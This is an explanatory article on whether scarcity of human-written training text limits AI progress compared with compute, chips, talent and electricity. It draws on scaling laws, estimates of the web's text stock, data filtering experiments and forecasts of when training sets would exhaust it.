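# Data scarcity as a bottleneck for AI progress, compared with compute, chips, talent and electricity

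## The inputs to AI development and what makes one a bottleneck

In AI, data scarcity is the prospect that developers of large language models will run short of human-written text to train them on. A language model learns by predicting text, and for years developers improved these models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text with more computing power. That method has a limit because the stock of human writing is finite. Developers also need computing power, the chips and electricity behind it, and skilled researchers and engineers. A shortage of any of these could slow progress before a shortage of text does.

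Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Will we run out of data?* that the only major limit developers had met so far was getting enough chips, and asked whether training text would become the next one. The answer depends on how a developer builds a model and on what counts as a limit.

### One model, from raw text to users

Suppose a developer wants a model with 70 billion parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Most of them are strengths of connections in the model's network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides model development into stages that use different resources.

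The developer first collects text, largely from the web, and filters out duplicates and harmful or useless material, which takes a lot of human labour. Software then cuts the text into tokens, the units a model processes. A token is a word or part of a word and averages about 0.8 English words, so 1.4 trillion tokens hold roughly 1.1 trillion words.

In the next stage, pretraining, the model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Pretraining requires a large amount of text. For leading models, it also requires tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the electricity to run them.

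In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters according to a score for each attempt. Bulk text matters much less here. The developer needs a training environment, which consists of tasks, tools for attempting them and an automatic scorer, plus chips to generate the attempts and people to design the tasks or judge the answers. Bengio and colleagues describe this later training as moderately compute-intensive and very labour-intensive, though data written by models is reducing the labour. They also report that, since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computing when models are used.

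A deployed model's parameters stay fixed while it answers requests, so serving users requires no training text. Serving uses chip time and electricity in proportion to the number of tokens the model processes. It can also supply some training data, since developers collect feedback from users and train on it.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and training compute is the total number of FLOP spent on training one model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the usual way to estimate it. Running the model on one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change each parameter takes about twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so with N parameters and D tokens

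C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, C is about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The rule leaves out some operations that grow with the length of the passage the model reads at once. These were a small part of the total in the models Kaplan and colleagues studied.

With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Several large models of the following two years, including GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion), trained on only about 300 billion tokens each. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 smaller models and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about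 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher.

If developers keep using 20 training tokens per parameter, the number of tokens they want grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires only ten times as much text.

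Behind the ratio lies a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. (It is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next; lower is better.) Hoffmann and colleagues proposed

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the part no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a model of finite size, and the third is the penalty for finite training data. Their published constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found a much better fit; the original fitting program had stopped too early. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, in agreement with the other two methods that Hoffmann and colleagues had used:

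L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The table applies this corrected formula to models with the dimensions of Chinchilla and Gopher.

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute by the 6ND rule | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.0815 | 0.0503 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.0752 | 0.1321 |
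| Predicted loss | 1.974 | 2.000 |
| Fall in loss from doubling N | 0.0175 | 0.0108 |
| Fall in loss from doubling D | 0.0168 | 0.0296 |

In the first column, doubling the parameters and doubling the text reduce the loss by almost the same amount, and each doubles the compute needed. The split between parameters and text is compute-optimal because the two reductions are nearly equal. If one were clearly larger, the developer should already have moved in that direction. The loss is 1.974, of which 1.817 is irreducible, and either doubling removes about a ninth of the rest. For a model of Gopher's dimensions, doubling the text reduces the loss nearly three times as much as doubling the parameters.

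The difference between 0.0175 and 0.0168 is not meaningful, because the standard error on B alone is more than half of B's value. The exponents are uncertain too. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes a refit to 217 of the smaller Chinchilla runs, which gives an α of 0.351 and a β of 0.459. With those values, the optimal model size would grow somewhat faster than the token count. All of those runs used less than 10^21 FLOP, hundreds of times less than Chinchilla itself, so the 20-to-1 ratio is a rule of thumb that becomes less certain the further it is extrapolated.

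### The marginal test

A bottleneck is the input for which a little more supply would raise progress most per unit of cost, for a given developer at a given time. By this definition, text was the bottleneck for Gopher, even though text was not scarce. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens came from the same collection as Gopher's and amounted to less than one pass over it. The developer had divided its compute badly between model size and training text, and it fixed the problem by changing the split. A bottleneck lasts only if something prevents the developer from getting more of the input, such as a law, a supplier with no spare capacity or a factory that takes years to build.

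How much a developer spends on an input is a poor guide to whether that input is a bottleneck. The relevant measure is elasticity, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. For example, a developer might spend $500 million on compute and $50 million on data, where 1% more compute raises some measure of capability by 0.3% and 1% more data raises it by 0.1%. The extra compute would cost $5 million and the extra data $500,000, so the data would raise capability more than three times as much per dollar, even though compute has the larger elasticity and costs ten times more in total. Villalobos and colleagues observed in 2024 that leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck.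 The spending pattern alone could not show which input was limiting the laboratories.

Running out of an input is also different from being bottlenecked by it. A developer that has used every available token once can train on the data again, or use its next chips to train a larger model on the same text, although the gains from larger models eventually level off if the dataset stays fixed. Chips can be the bottleneck even while factories keep producing them.

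Some inputs will become bottlenecks only later. Under the square-root rule, a developer at Chinchilla's scale with access to a hundred times Chinchilla's text could increase its compute ten thousandfold before compute-optimal training required more text than it had. Chips can therefore be the bottleneck today even if text is forecast to run out in some future year.

### Training runs, experiments and users

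The answer also depends on the activity. Most of developers' spending on research and development compute goes to work other than the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. Their estimates for two much smaller Chinese companies were 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai). The rest went to experiments, generating training data with models, and other research. These figures cover only three companies and measure spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so they may account for a smaller share of the operations performed than of the spending.

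Experiments can reuse the same text, so a laboratory whose researchers are waiting for chips to test their ideas would gain little from another trillion tokens, even if its next final training run could use them. Which input is the bottleneck also depends on the developer's size. Epoch AI, the research institute that published Denain and Wu's estimates, argues that laboratories with little compute are pushed towards risky ideas for saving it, while a failed attempt costs much more for a laboratory whose training runs are many times larger.

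Serving users competes with AI development for chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving its products. For a model with N parameters, processing a token in use takes about 2N FLOP, a third of the 6N it takes in training under the 6ND rule. A model pretrained on 1.4 trillion tokens will therefore have used about as much compute serving users as in pretraining once it has processed 4.2 trillion tokens in use.

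*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A developer that expects heavy use will often prefer a smaller model trained on more text, because it costs less to run. This is called overtraining, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Llama 3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, was overtrained by a factor of ten. A shortage of chips for running models can therefore increase the demand for text.

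### How far one input can replace another

Whether a scarce input holds back progress depends on how easily developers can substitute other inputs for it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, which is distinct from the elasticity in the marginal test. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs a developer uses when their relative price changes by 1%. If chip time becomes 1% more expensive relative to researchers' time and σ is 2, the developer uses about 2% less chip time per researcher. If σ is 0.5, it uses only about 0.5% less and spends a larger share of its budget on chip time.

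Suppose research progress depends equally on two inputs, research effort and compute for experiments. Coding agents then raise research effort tenfold while the supply of chips stays the same. In the standard formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, progress rises to 4.3 times its former rate when σ is 2. Researchers and agents make up for the fixed supply of chips, perhaps by designing tests that need less compute or by ruling out weak ideas before testing them. When σ is 0.5, progress rises to only 1.8 times its former rate, and further effort can't raise it past 2 times. Compute has become the bottleneck, even though its supply hasn't changed, because each idea still needs an experiment.

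Nobody has established which case better describes AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found strong substitution with one model and almost none with another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity of substitution between 0 and 1 across research tasks, so the tasks left to humans can delay the rest.

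Text and parameters can also substitute for each other, up to a point. By the corrected loss formula, a developer with half of Chinchilla's training text could match its loss with about 2.4 times the parameters, using about 20% more training compute. With a quarter of the text, it would need about 15 times the parameters and nearly four times the compute. With a tenth of the text, even an arbitrarily large model could not match Chinchilla's loss.

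## How much human text exists and how much is usable

Nobody has a catalogue of all human writing, so researchers use samples to estimate how much exists. Villalobos and colleagues put the usable supply of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, some 200 times what Chinchilla trained on. They first estimated the raw stock, meaning all text of a given kind before filtering. From this they derived the effective stock, which excludes low-quality text and adds the benefit of repeated training on the rest.

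### Counting web pages

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages. They put the plain text on an average page at about 7,000 bytes and the length of a token at about 4 bytes, so the raw stock is

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

The number of pages in Google's index is the least certain part of the estimate. The researchers chose 100 words, measured what share of a large sample of clean web pages contains each one, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on 1% of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion pages containing it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Estimates from the 100 words had a median of 250 billion, a mean of 330 billion and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. They used the counts that Google supplies to programmers, but the ordinary search page shows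 about half as many results for the same words.

The total amount of text on the web is also hard to estimate because the English share is uncertain. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, are in English, but one observatory put the English share of web content at about 20% in 2023. If the lower figure is right, the total could be up to 2.25 times as large as estimated.

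The figure of 4 bytes per token is also only an average. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) finds such rules of thumb too simple, because token length varies with the kind of text. In tests by Villalobos and colleagues, GPT-2's tokenizer averaged 4.15 characters per token on book text and 2.53 on computer code. Errors of this size matter little, however, because the page count could be wrong by a factor of four.

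Their simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in these quantities, gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. The median is higher than the simple product of 440 trillion, probably because the interval for the page count is lopsided. It runs from two-fifths of the median of 250 billion pages to almost five times that median. The geometric midpoint of this range is about 350 billion pages, so a smooth curve fitted to it has a centre above 250 billion. The difference between 440 and 510 trillion tokens is small compared with the simulation's 95% interval, whose top is 16 times its bottom.

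By the same formula, Common Crawl, the starting point for most open training datasets, held about 75 billion distinct pages in 2024, or 130 trillion tokens. Other papers give larger figures. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives more than 300 billion pages, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) used a pool of 240 trillion tokens that Common Crawl had collected before 2023. These figures most likely count a page again each time the crawler returned to it. Common Crawl's archives overlap, and *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) reports that it has released more than 90 of them since 2013, each with 2 to 3 billion pages.

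Paris and his co-authors, who work at the Common Crawl Foundation, describe each archive as a partial sample of the web. The foundation limits how many pages its crawler takes from each site and favours well-connected sites. Filtering can't recover pages the crawler never fetched, so a developer that wants the rest of the 510 trillion tokens needs a crawler with wider reach.

### From raw text to the effective stock

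Much of the raw web is duplicate text, menus and spam. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers would keep 10% to 40% of web text after removing duplicates, which is 51 to 204 trillion of the 510 trillion tokens. They then adjusted for repeated passes over the data, which they estimated make the text worth two to five times its size.

The least favourable combination is 510 trillion × 10% × 2, or about 100 trillion tokens. The most favourable is 510 trillion × 40% × 5, or about 1,000 trillion. Using the geometric midpoint of each range, with 20% of the text kept and a multiplier of 3.2, gives about 320 trillion. The published estimate is 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This calculation holds the raw stock fixed, so it shows how the parts combine but does not replace the simulation.

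One weakness is that the 10–40% range applies to text without duplicates, while the raw stock counts pages in an index that may contain many near-copies. FineWeb, a filtered English dataset drawn from Common Crawl, has 15 trillion tokens, but removing every duplicate would leave only 3 or 4 trillion, according to Educating Silicon's blog post *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024). Many of FineWeb's duplicates probably come from repeated crawls of the same page, so the loss across Google's index should be smaller.

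Educating Silicon estimated the amount of high-quality web text at 60 to 160 trillion tokens, close to the 51 to 204 trillion above. The blogger calls the reasoning behind the estimate extremely crude, so it only mildly supports the earlier range. Traditional sources of good writing would add little. The blogger puts every distinct book ever published at about 21 trillion tokens, all academic articles at 1 trillion and public computer code at 0.8 trillion. US federal court documents hold another 2.7 trillion, but the courts charge 10 cents a page, so downloading them all would cost about $1 billion.

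No newer count of the whole stock seems to have replaced these two. As recently as May 2026, Mohri and colleagues used Villalobos and colleagues' figure for the size of the internet.

### Why the 2022 estimate was so much lower

The paper's 2022 version estimated the stock of high-quality text at only about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it up by 2024. Its central estimate of the raw stock was 740 trillion words, or more than 900 trillion tokens, which is at least as large as the later version's estimate, but the interval spanned three orders of magnitude.

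The low figure came from how Villalobos and colleagues defined quality. They examined three well-known training collections and found books, scientific papers, news, code, Wikipedia and selected web pages. People had already judged all of this material useful, for instance through peer review or by recommending a link. Books, papers and code made up 30 to 50% of a typical collection. The researchers estimated that the world had 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words of digitised books, 0.6 to 1 trillion words of papers and 0.3 to 4.2 trillion words of public code. They scaled up the total of these three, assuming a larger collection would keep the same proportions, and arrived at 9 trillion words.

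Under that assumption, the number of books and papers limited how much web text a developer could use. Penedo and colleagues removed this limit in 2023 when they found that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than the curated collections. Villalobos and colleagues explain that this finding raised the estimate fivefold. In the same year, Muennighoff and colleagues found that models could make several passes over a dataset without much loss, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. Together, the two findings raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, not far from the 300 trillion in the 2024 version. By then, Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the entire high-quality stock in the 2022 estimate.

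The estimate of usable text rose thirtyfold in two years because of experiments on what models can learn from, while the web changed little. The newer estimate also depends on two judgements about training, the 10–40% cut and the value of repetition, and further experiments could raise or lower it.

### Testing the definition of quality

Developers measure text quality with software. Simple rules remove pages with too many repeated lines or too few ordinary words. A classifier, usually a small model trained on examples of good and bad text, then scores what remains. The developer picks a threshold score, and a strict one can remove nearly everything. According to *FLUX* (2026), which describes a filtering method for Common Crawl, the main challenge with rule-based filters is balancing the number of tokens kept against the quality of the dataset.

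Mohri and colleagues measured how much text five filters leave from a random sample of Common Crawl. For comparison, *OPEN-1B* (2026), a fully documented training run, drew on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, and kept only documents with a score of at least 3. *The German Commons* (2025) collected openly licensed German text.

| Starting text | Filter | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
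| Common Crawl sample | At least two common English words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| Common Crawl sample | Limit on repeated passages | 45.3% |
| Common Crawl sample | English only | 28.2% |
| Common Crawl sample | RefinedWeb: the three filters above and similar ones | 13% |
| Common Crawl sample | DCLM-Baseline: RefinedWeb, then removal of duplicates and a quality classifier | 2.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational score of at least 3 | about 25% |
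| Openly licensed German text | Processing for *The German Commons* | 50.7% |

DCLM-Baseline keeps 2.1% of the text, far less than the 10–40% that Villalobos and colleagues assumed, but most of the loss comes from the English filter, which removes 72% of the text regardless of quality. Of the English text, RefinedWeb keeps about 46% and DCLM-Baseline about 7%. The German collection kept half of its 305 billion tokens because it started from selected sources such as journals and Wikibooks.

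Even so, strict filters leave little text by current training standards. DCLM-Baseline contains 3.8 trillion tokens, while a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion at 20 tokens per parameter. Developers who want more have to combine sources. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports training on 20.7 trillion tokens from code, PDF documents, text written by models, and web pages that its classifiers rated as high-quality. Adding up the sizes of open datasets would count some text twice, because many of them come from the same crawls. The *OPEN-1B* team, for instance, left the overlap between DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu in its data.

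Filters also discard usable text. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports that the developers of a Turkish model first kept only web pages with quality labels of 3, 4 or 5. They lowered the threshold after checking the discarded pages at label 2 and finding that most were genuine news, stock-market reports, recipes and articles. Words that looked like spam were mostly false alarms, such as "bet" inside "Betondan", a form of the Turkish word for concrete.

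Mohri and colleagues tested whether filtering helps at all once text is scarce and compute is plentiful. They took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of different sizes on each version for many passes. They then measured how well the models predicted text from three cleaner datasets. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute, but the best with models of 330 million parameters or more and enough passes. For their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, they saw no sign that the unfiltered text would ever overtake four of the five filtered versions.

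They also deliberately added junk documents with their words in random order. These made the small models worse, but helped a model with 330 million parameters after enough training. The larger model probably benefited because a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris" close together, and a larger model can learn from that without confusing the scrambled text with normal prose.

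This result follows partly from the experiment's design, because DCLM-Baseline reduces 670 million tokens to about 14 million, which a large model can exhaust quickly. But a developer that has run out of filtered text is in the same position, so the experiment is directly relevant to scarcity. Its weakness is its small scale compared with real training. Mohri and colleagues used pools of at most 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to 240 trillion, where they expect unfiltered text to overtake RefinedWeb at about 10^30 FLOP, more than a million times Chinchilla's training compute.

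If the pattern holds at that scale, the usable share of the web depends on the developer's compute. The 10–40% range would describe what was worth keeping at the compute budgets of the early 2020s, and a developer with far more compute could use much of the rest. The extra text would still be less useful per token than the text filters already keep.

### New pages, private text, images and video

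Villalobos and colleagues found that the size of Google's index rose and fell over the previous decade with no clear trend. This may be because old pages vanish about as fast as new ones appear. Most studies the researchers cite find that between 2% and 16% of links break each year. Google may also be keeping its index at a chosen size.

A growing share of new web text comes from language models. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran an AI-text detector on some 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl. In a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages published after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was over a third. The detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages from before that release, so false positives explain little of the rise. The study did not measure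 page length, but it suggests that human writing on the web is growing more slowly than the number of pages.

Much larger stocks lie outside the public web. The table gives estimates by Villalobos and colleagues, who converted images and video into an equivalent number of text tokens.

| Stock | Trillions of tokens | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | Developers already use it heavily |
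| Web pages in Google's index | 510 | Requires a larger crawler |
| Closed platforms | 760 | Owners control access |
| Instant messages | over 1,000 | Privacy, and unknown value for training |
| Email | 625 | Privacy, and many duplicates |
| Whole web, from the number of internet users | 3,100 | Includes text that crawlers cannot reach |
| Images | a few hundred | Uncertain value as a replacement for text |
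| Video | about 1,000 | Uncertain value as a replacement for text |

The estimate for the whole web multiplies the total number of years that people have spent online by the typical amount a user writes per year. It therefore measures how much people have written, whether or not a developer could collect it, and is a poor guide to how much text is available for training.

For the total on closed platforms, the researchers estimated the amount of text on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit and divided each amount by the platform's share of web traffic. The Facebook estimate implied a total of 3,000 trillion tokens, while the estimate for Reddit, an open site included as a check, implied only 140 trillion. The 760 trillion figure is an average of the four results, and the researchers expect it to be right only to within a factor of ten.

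The figures for private messages are no more reliable. The estimate for instant messages converts an average of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, but at 0.8 words per token the result should be about 7. The email figure of 625 trillion tokens covers a single year's output. Educating Silicon estimated 650 trillion tokens of stored instant messages and 1,200 trillion of stored email.

Private text is a poor source of extra training data for most developers. Villalobos and colleagues left it out of the effective stock because of legal problems and because it is split among competing companies. A company could use at most its own part. Educating Silicon estimated that Gmail holds around 400 trillion tokens and Facebook posts 140 trillion, but noted that Meta had reportedly used no user data to train Llama 3.

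Images and video are easier to obtain, but it is unclear how much text they are equivalent to. One estimate is that an image holds as much information as three or more text tokens, while the software that feeds images to models often uses hundreds of tokens per image. Villalobos and colleagues chose about 30 as a compromise. People take about two trillion photographs a year, so ten years of them would equal about 600 trillion tokens at 30 tokens each, but only 60 trillion at three. Most of these photographs may never appear on a public web page.

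The video estimate treats every second as a separate image. People upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube each year, or roughly 300 trillion tokens over ten years at 30 tokens a second. The paper gives 100 trillion, so its total for all video may be too low by a factor of three. Educating Silicon estimated that transcripts of all useful speech on YouTube would yield only 7 trillion tokens. Video is therefore a large reserve only if what models learn from the images can replace text.

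People can produce new video more cheaply than new writing. Manufacturers made 7 billion camera sensors in 2020. If all of them recorded for a year, they would produce about a thousand times as much video as is now on the web.

### Unequal supply between languages

The hundreds of trillions of tokens on the web are split unevenly between languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese, according to figures from the website tracker W3Techs cited in Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026). If Chinese has the same share of the 510 trillion tokens in Google's index, the raw stock is about 6.6 trillion tokens. Keeping 10–40% of it leaves 0.7–2.7 trillion, at most a fifth of what Llama 3 was trained on.

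Much Chinese writing and speech is inside apps, and Stan reports that WeChat and Douyin do not share data with outside developers. Educating Silicon estimated that Weibo, a Chinese social network, holds 38 trillion tokens of text, nearly six times the figure for all Chinese pages in the index. The measured Chinese share may also be too low, because Villalobos and colleagues warned that both Google and Common Crawl might overrepresent the English-speaking world or the West.

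The Chinese government is trying to increase the supply through a plan, announced by its National Data Administration in June 2026, to build validated training datasets by 2028 for manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture, self-driving vehicles and robots. These datasets could help specialised models a good deal, but they would not replace a broad supply of everyday Chinese prose. Developers can also train on other languages, as with *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, whose web text was a mixture of English and Chinese. The shortage is therefore more likely to weaken a model's knowledge of Chinese life and usage than to stop developers from training large models.

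Smaller languages have much less text, and in some it is already scarce. *The German Commons* contains 155 billion tokens of openly licensed text, enough for a compute-optimal model of about 8 billion parameters. *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Generative Language Modelling for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a review of work on languages with little digital text, found that training sets averaged 390,000 sentences. At 20 words a sentence, that is about 10 million tokens, which would suit a model with half a million parameters. Khmer models were trained on 70,000 to 579,000 sentences.

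## When training would use up the text

The stock of text, both in English and on the web as a whole, is still far larger than any training set a developer has disclosed. The date when it would be used up therefore depends mainly on how fast training sets grow. Villalobos and colleagues projected this growth in two ways and compared it with their estimate of the stock, about 300 trillion tokens. They count the text as fully used when the largest training run takes in as much as the stock contains, though other developers can still train on the same text.

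### Two projections of demand

One projection assumes that training datasets keep growing at their past rate. Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, dataset size grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.0). The largest datasets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. At 2.4 times a year, they would reach 300 trillion in 3.9 years, which is 2028. It would take 5.3 years at the low end of the interval and 3.1 years at the high end.

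The other projection starts from training compute, C. A compute-optimal model has about 20 training tokens per parameter, so N = D/20. Putting this into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore

D = √(20C/6).

The formula √(20C/6), where C is training compute in FLOP, gives about 41 trillion tokens for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 408 trillion for a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The models would have about 2 trillion and 20 trillion parameters, respectively.

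The future values of C come from an earlier forecast based on compute growth from 2010 to 2022. That forecast allows for limits on spending and hardware, so projected demand for text follows the historical trend until about 2030 and then slows down. Datasets grew in the past largely because compute did, so the agreement until 2030 is not independent confirmation of the projection. If compute grows fivefold a year, the formula implies that demand for text grows by √5, or about 2.2 times a year, which is close to the historical 2.4.

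Villalobos and colleagues gave the two projections equal weight. The combined forecast has a median of 2028 and an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The largest run at the median date would use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP and train on roughly 400 trillion tokens. That exceeds the estimated stock of 300 trillion, presumably because the researchers let the stock grow by 0 to 10% a year in the meantime. The effective stock counts repeated passes, so at the midpoint multiplier of 3.2, the run would use about 125 trillion distinct tokens, each about three times.

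Large errors in estimates of the stock of text move the date only a little, because demand grows so quickly. Villalobos told Nicola Jones, for a December 2024 feature in Nature, that ten times as much text would allow only about three more years of scaling. Adding all the text on closed platforms and in messaging apps would delay the date by about a year and a half. If the web grew by 20% a year for a decade instead of 10%, the extra text would cover roughly one more year of growth in demand. Villalobos and colleagues also calculated that paying ten million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

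### How overtraining brings the date forward

The formula assumes compute-optimal training, but developers often overtrain. Overtraining fivefold means using 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20. With the same compute, the dataset grows and the model shrinks by a factor of √5, so a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs 91 trillion tokens instead of 41 trillion.

Llama 3-70B, for instance, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The compute-optimal dataset for that budget would have been 4.6 trillion tokens.

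To estimate how much developers might overtrain, Villalobos and colleagues built a simple model of a company that divides a fixed compute budget between training and serving users. Demand for its product rises when the model's loss falls, and drops when the price rises. If customers are only slightly sensitive to price, the most profitable policy is close to compute-optimal training. If they are more sensitive to price, it is about fivefold overtraining, and if they also care more about quality, it can reach a hundredfold. Fivefold overtraining brings the date forward to 2027, at about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, and hundredfold overtraining brings it forward to 2025.

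The 2025 date has passed without any sign that a developer used the whole stock. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with hundredfold overtraining would need 408 trillion tokens, and the dataset sizes published since then are around a tenth of that or less. One reason is that developers overtrain their largest models less. Llama 3-8B was trained at nearly 100 times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, compared with 11 times for the 70B version. The profit model also leaves out the cost of collecting text. A company close to the limit can train a larger model on the text it has and accept higher serving costs. The earlier dates are therefore when overtraining at that level has to stop, and compute-optimal training could continue for some time afterwards.

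### What developers have disclosed since

Training compute has roughly followed the forecast. In 2024, Epoch AI put its growth at 4 to 5 times a year. By September 2026, it estimated that compute for frontier language models had grown about 5 times a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6). The largest training run it knew of was for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, which implies average growth of 4.3 times a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, they will reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in the spring of 2028, or late that year if they grow fourfold.

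However, Grok 4 was still the largest known run 14 months after its release. Had the fivefold trend continued, the largest run by then would have used about 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP and needed more than 100 trillion tokens. Either growth has slowed or developers no longer publish enough for outsiders to estimate it. There is some reason to expect slower growth, since the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If training runs grew at that rate, they would not reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP until mid-2030.

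The formula also overstates the demand for text if part of the compute goes to reinforcement learning, which uses little text. If half of Grok 4's compute went to reinforcement learning, the compute-optimal dataset for the other half would be 29 trillion tokens instead of 41 trillion.

Dataset sizes are easier to check, but only for developers that publish them. At the historical growth rate, 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would grow to 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Published sizes were above this trend in 2025, when *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) included a multilingual model trained on 36 trillion tokens, but they have since fallen below it. The table draws on *Kimi K2* (2025), *GLM-5* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026), with Llama 3 for comparison. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for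 any one token, and the compute column applies the 6ND rule to them.

| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens per active parameter | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B (2024) | 15 | 70 | 70 | 210 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 | 1,000 | 32 | 480 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 28.5 | 744 | 40 | 710 | 6.8 × 10^24 |
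| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 32 | 284 | 13 | 2,500 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 | 1,600 | 49 | 670 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B (2026) | 10.5 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 1,200 | 5.4 × 10^23 |
| K2-Horizon 32B (2026) | 22 | 32 | 32 | 680 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| K2-Horizon 36B (2026) | 22 | 36 | 4.7 | 4,700 | 6.2 × 10^23 |
| K2-Horizon 375B (2026) | 15.1 | 376 | 23.6 | 640 | 2.1 × 10^24 |

None of these datasets comes near 300 trillion tokens, and the smaller open models used even less. Olmo 3, for example, was trained on about 6 trillion tokens and SmolLM3 on about 11 trillion, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

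The developers in the table had much less compute than the leading companies, so the slow growth in published sizes doesn't show that text is running out. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a fiftieth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. A compute-optimal dense model trained with the same compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need fewer than 6 trillion tokens.

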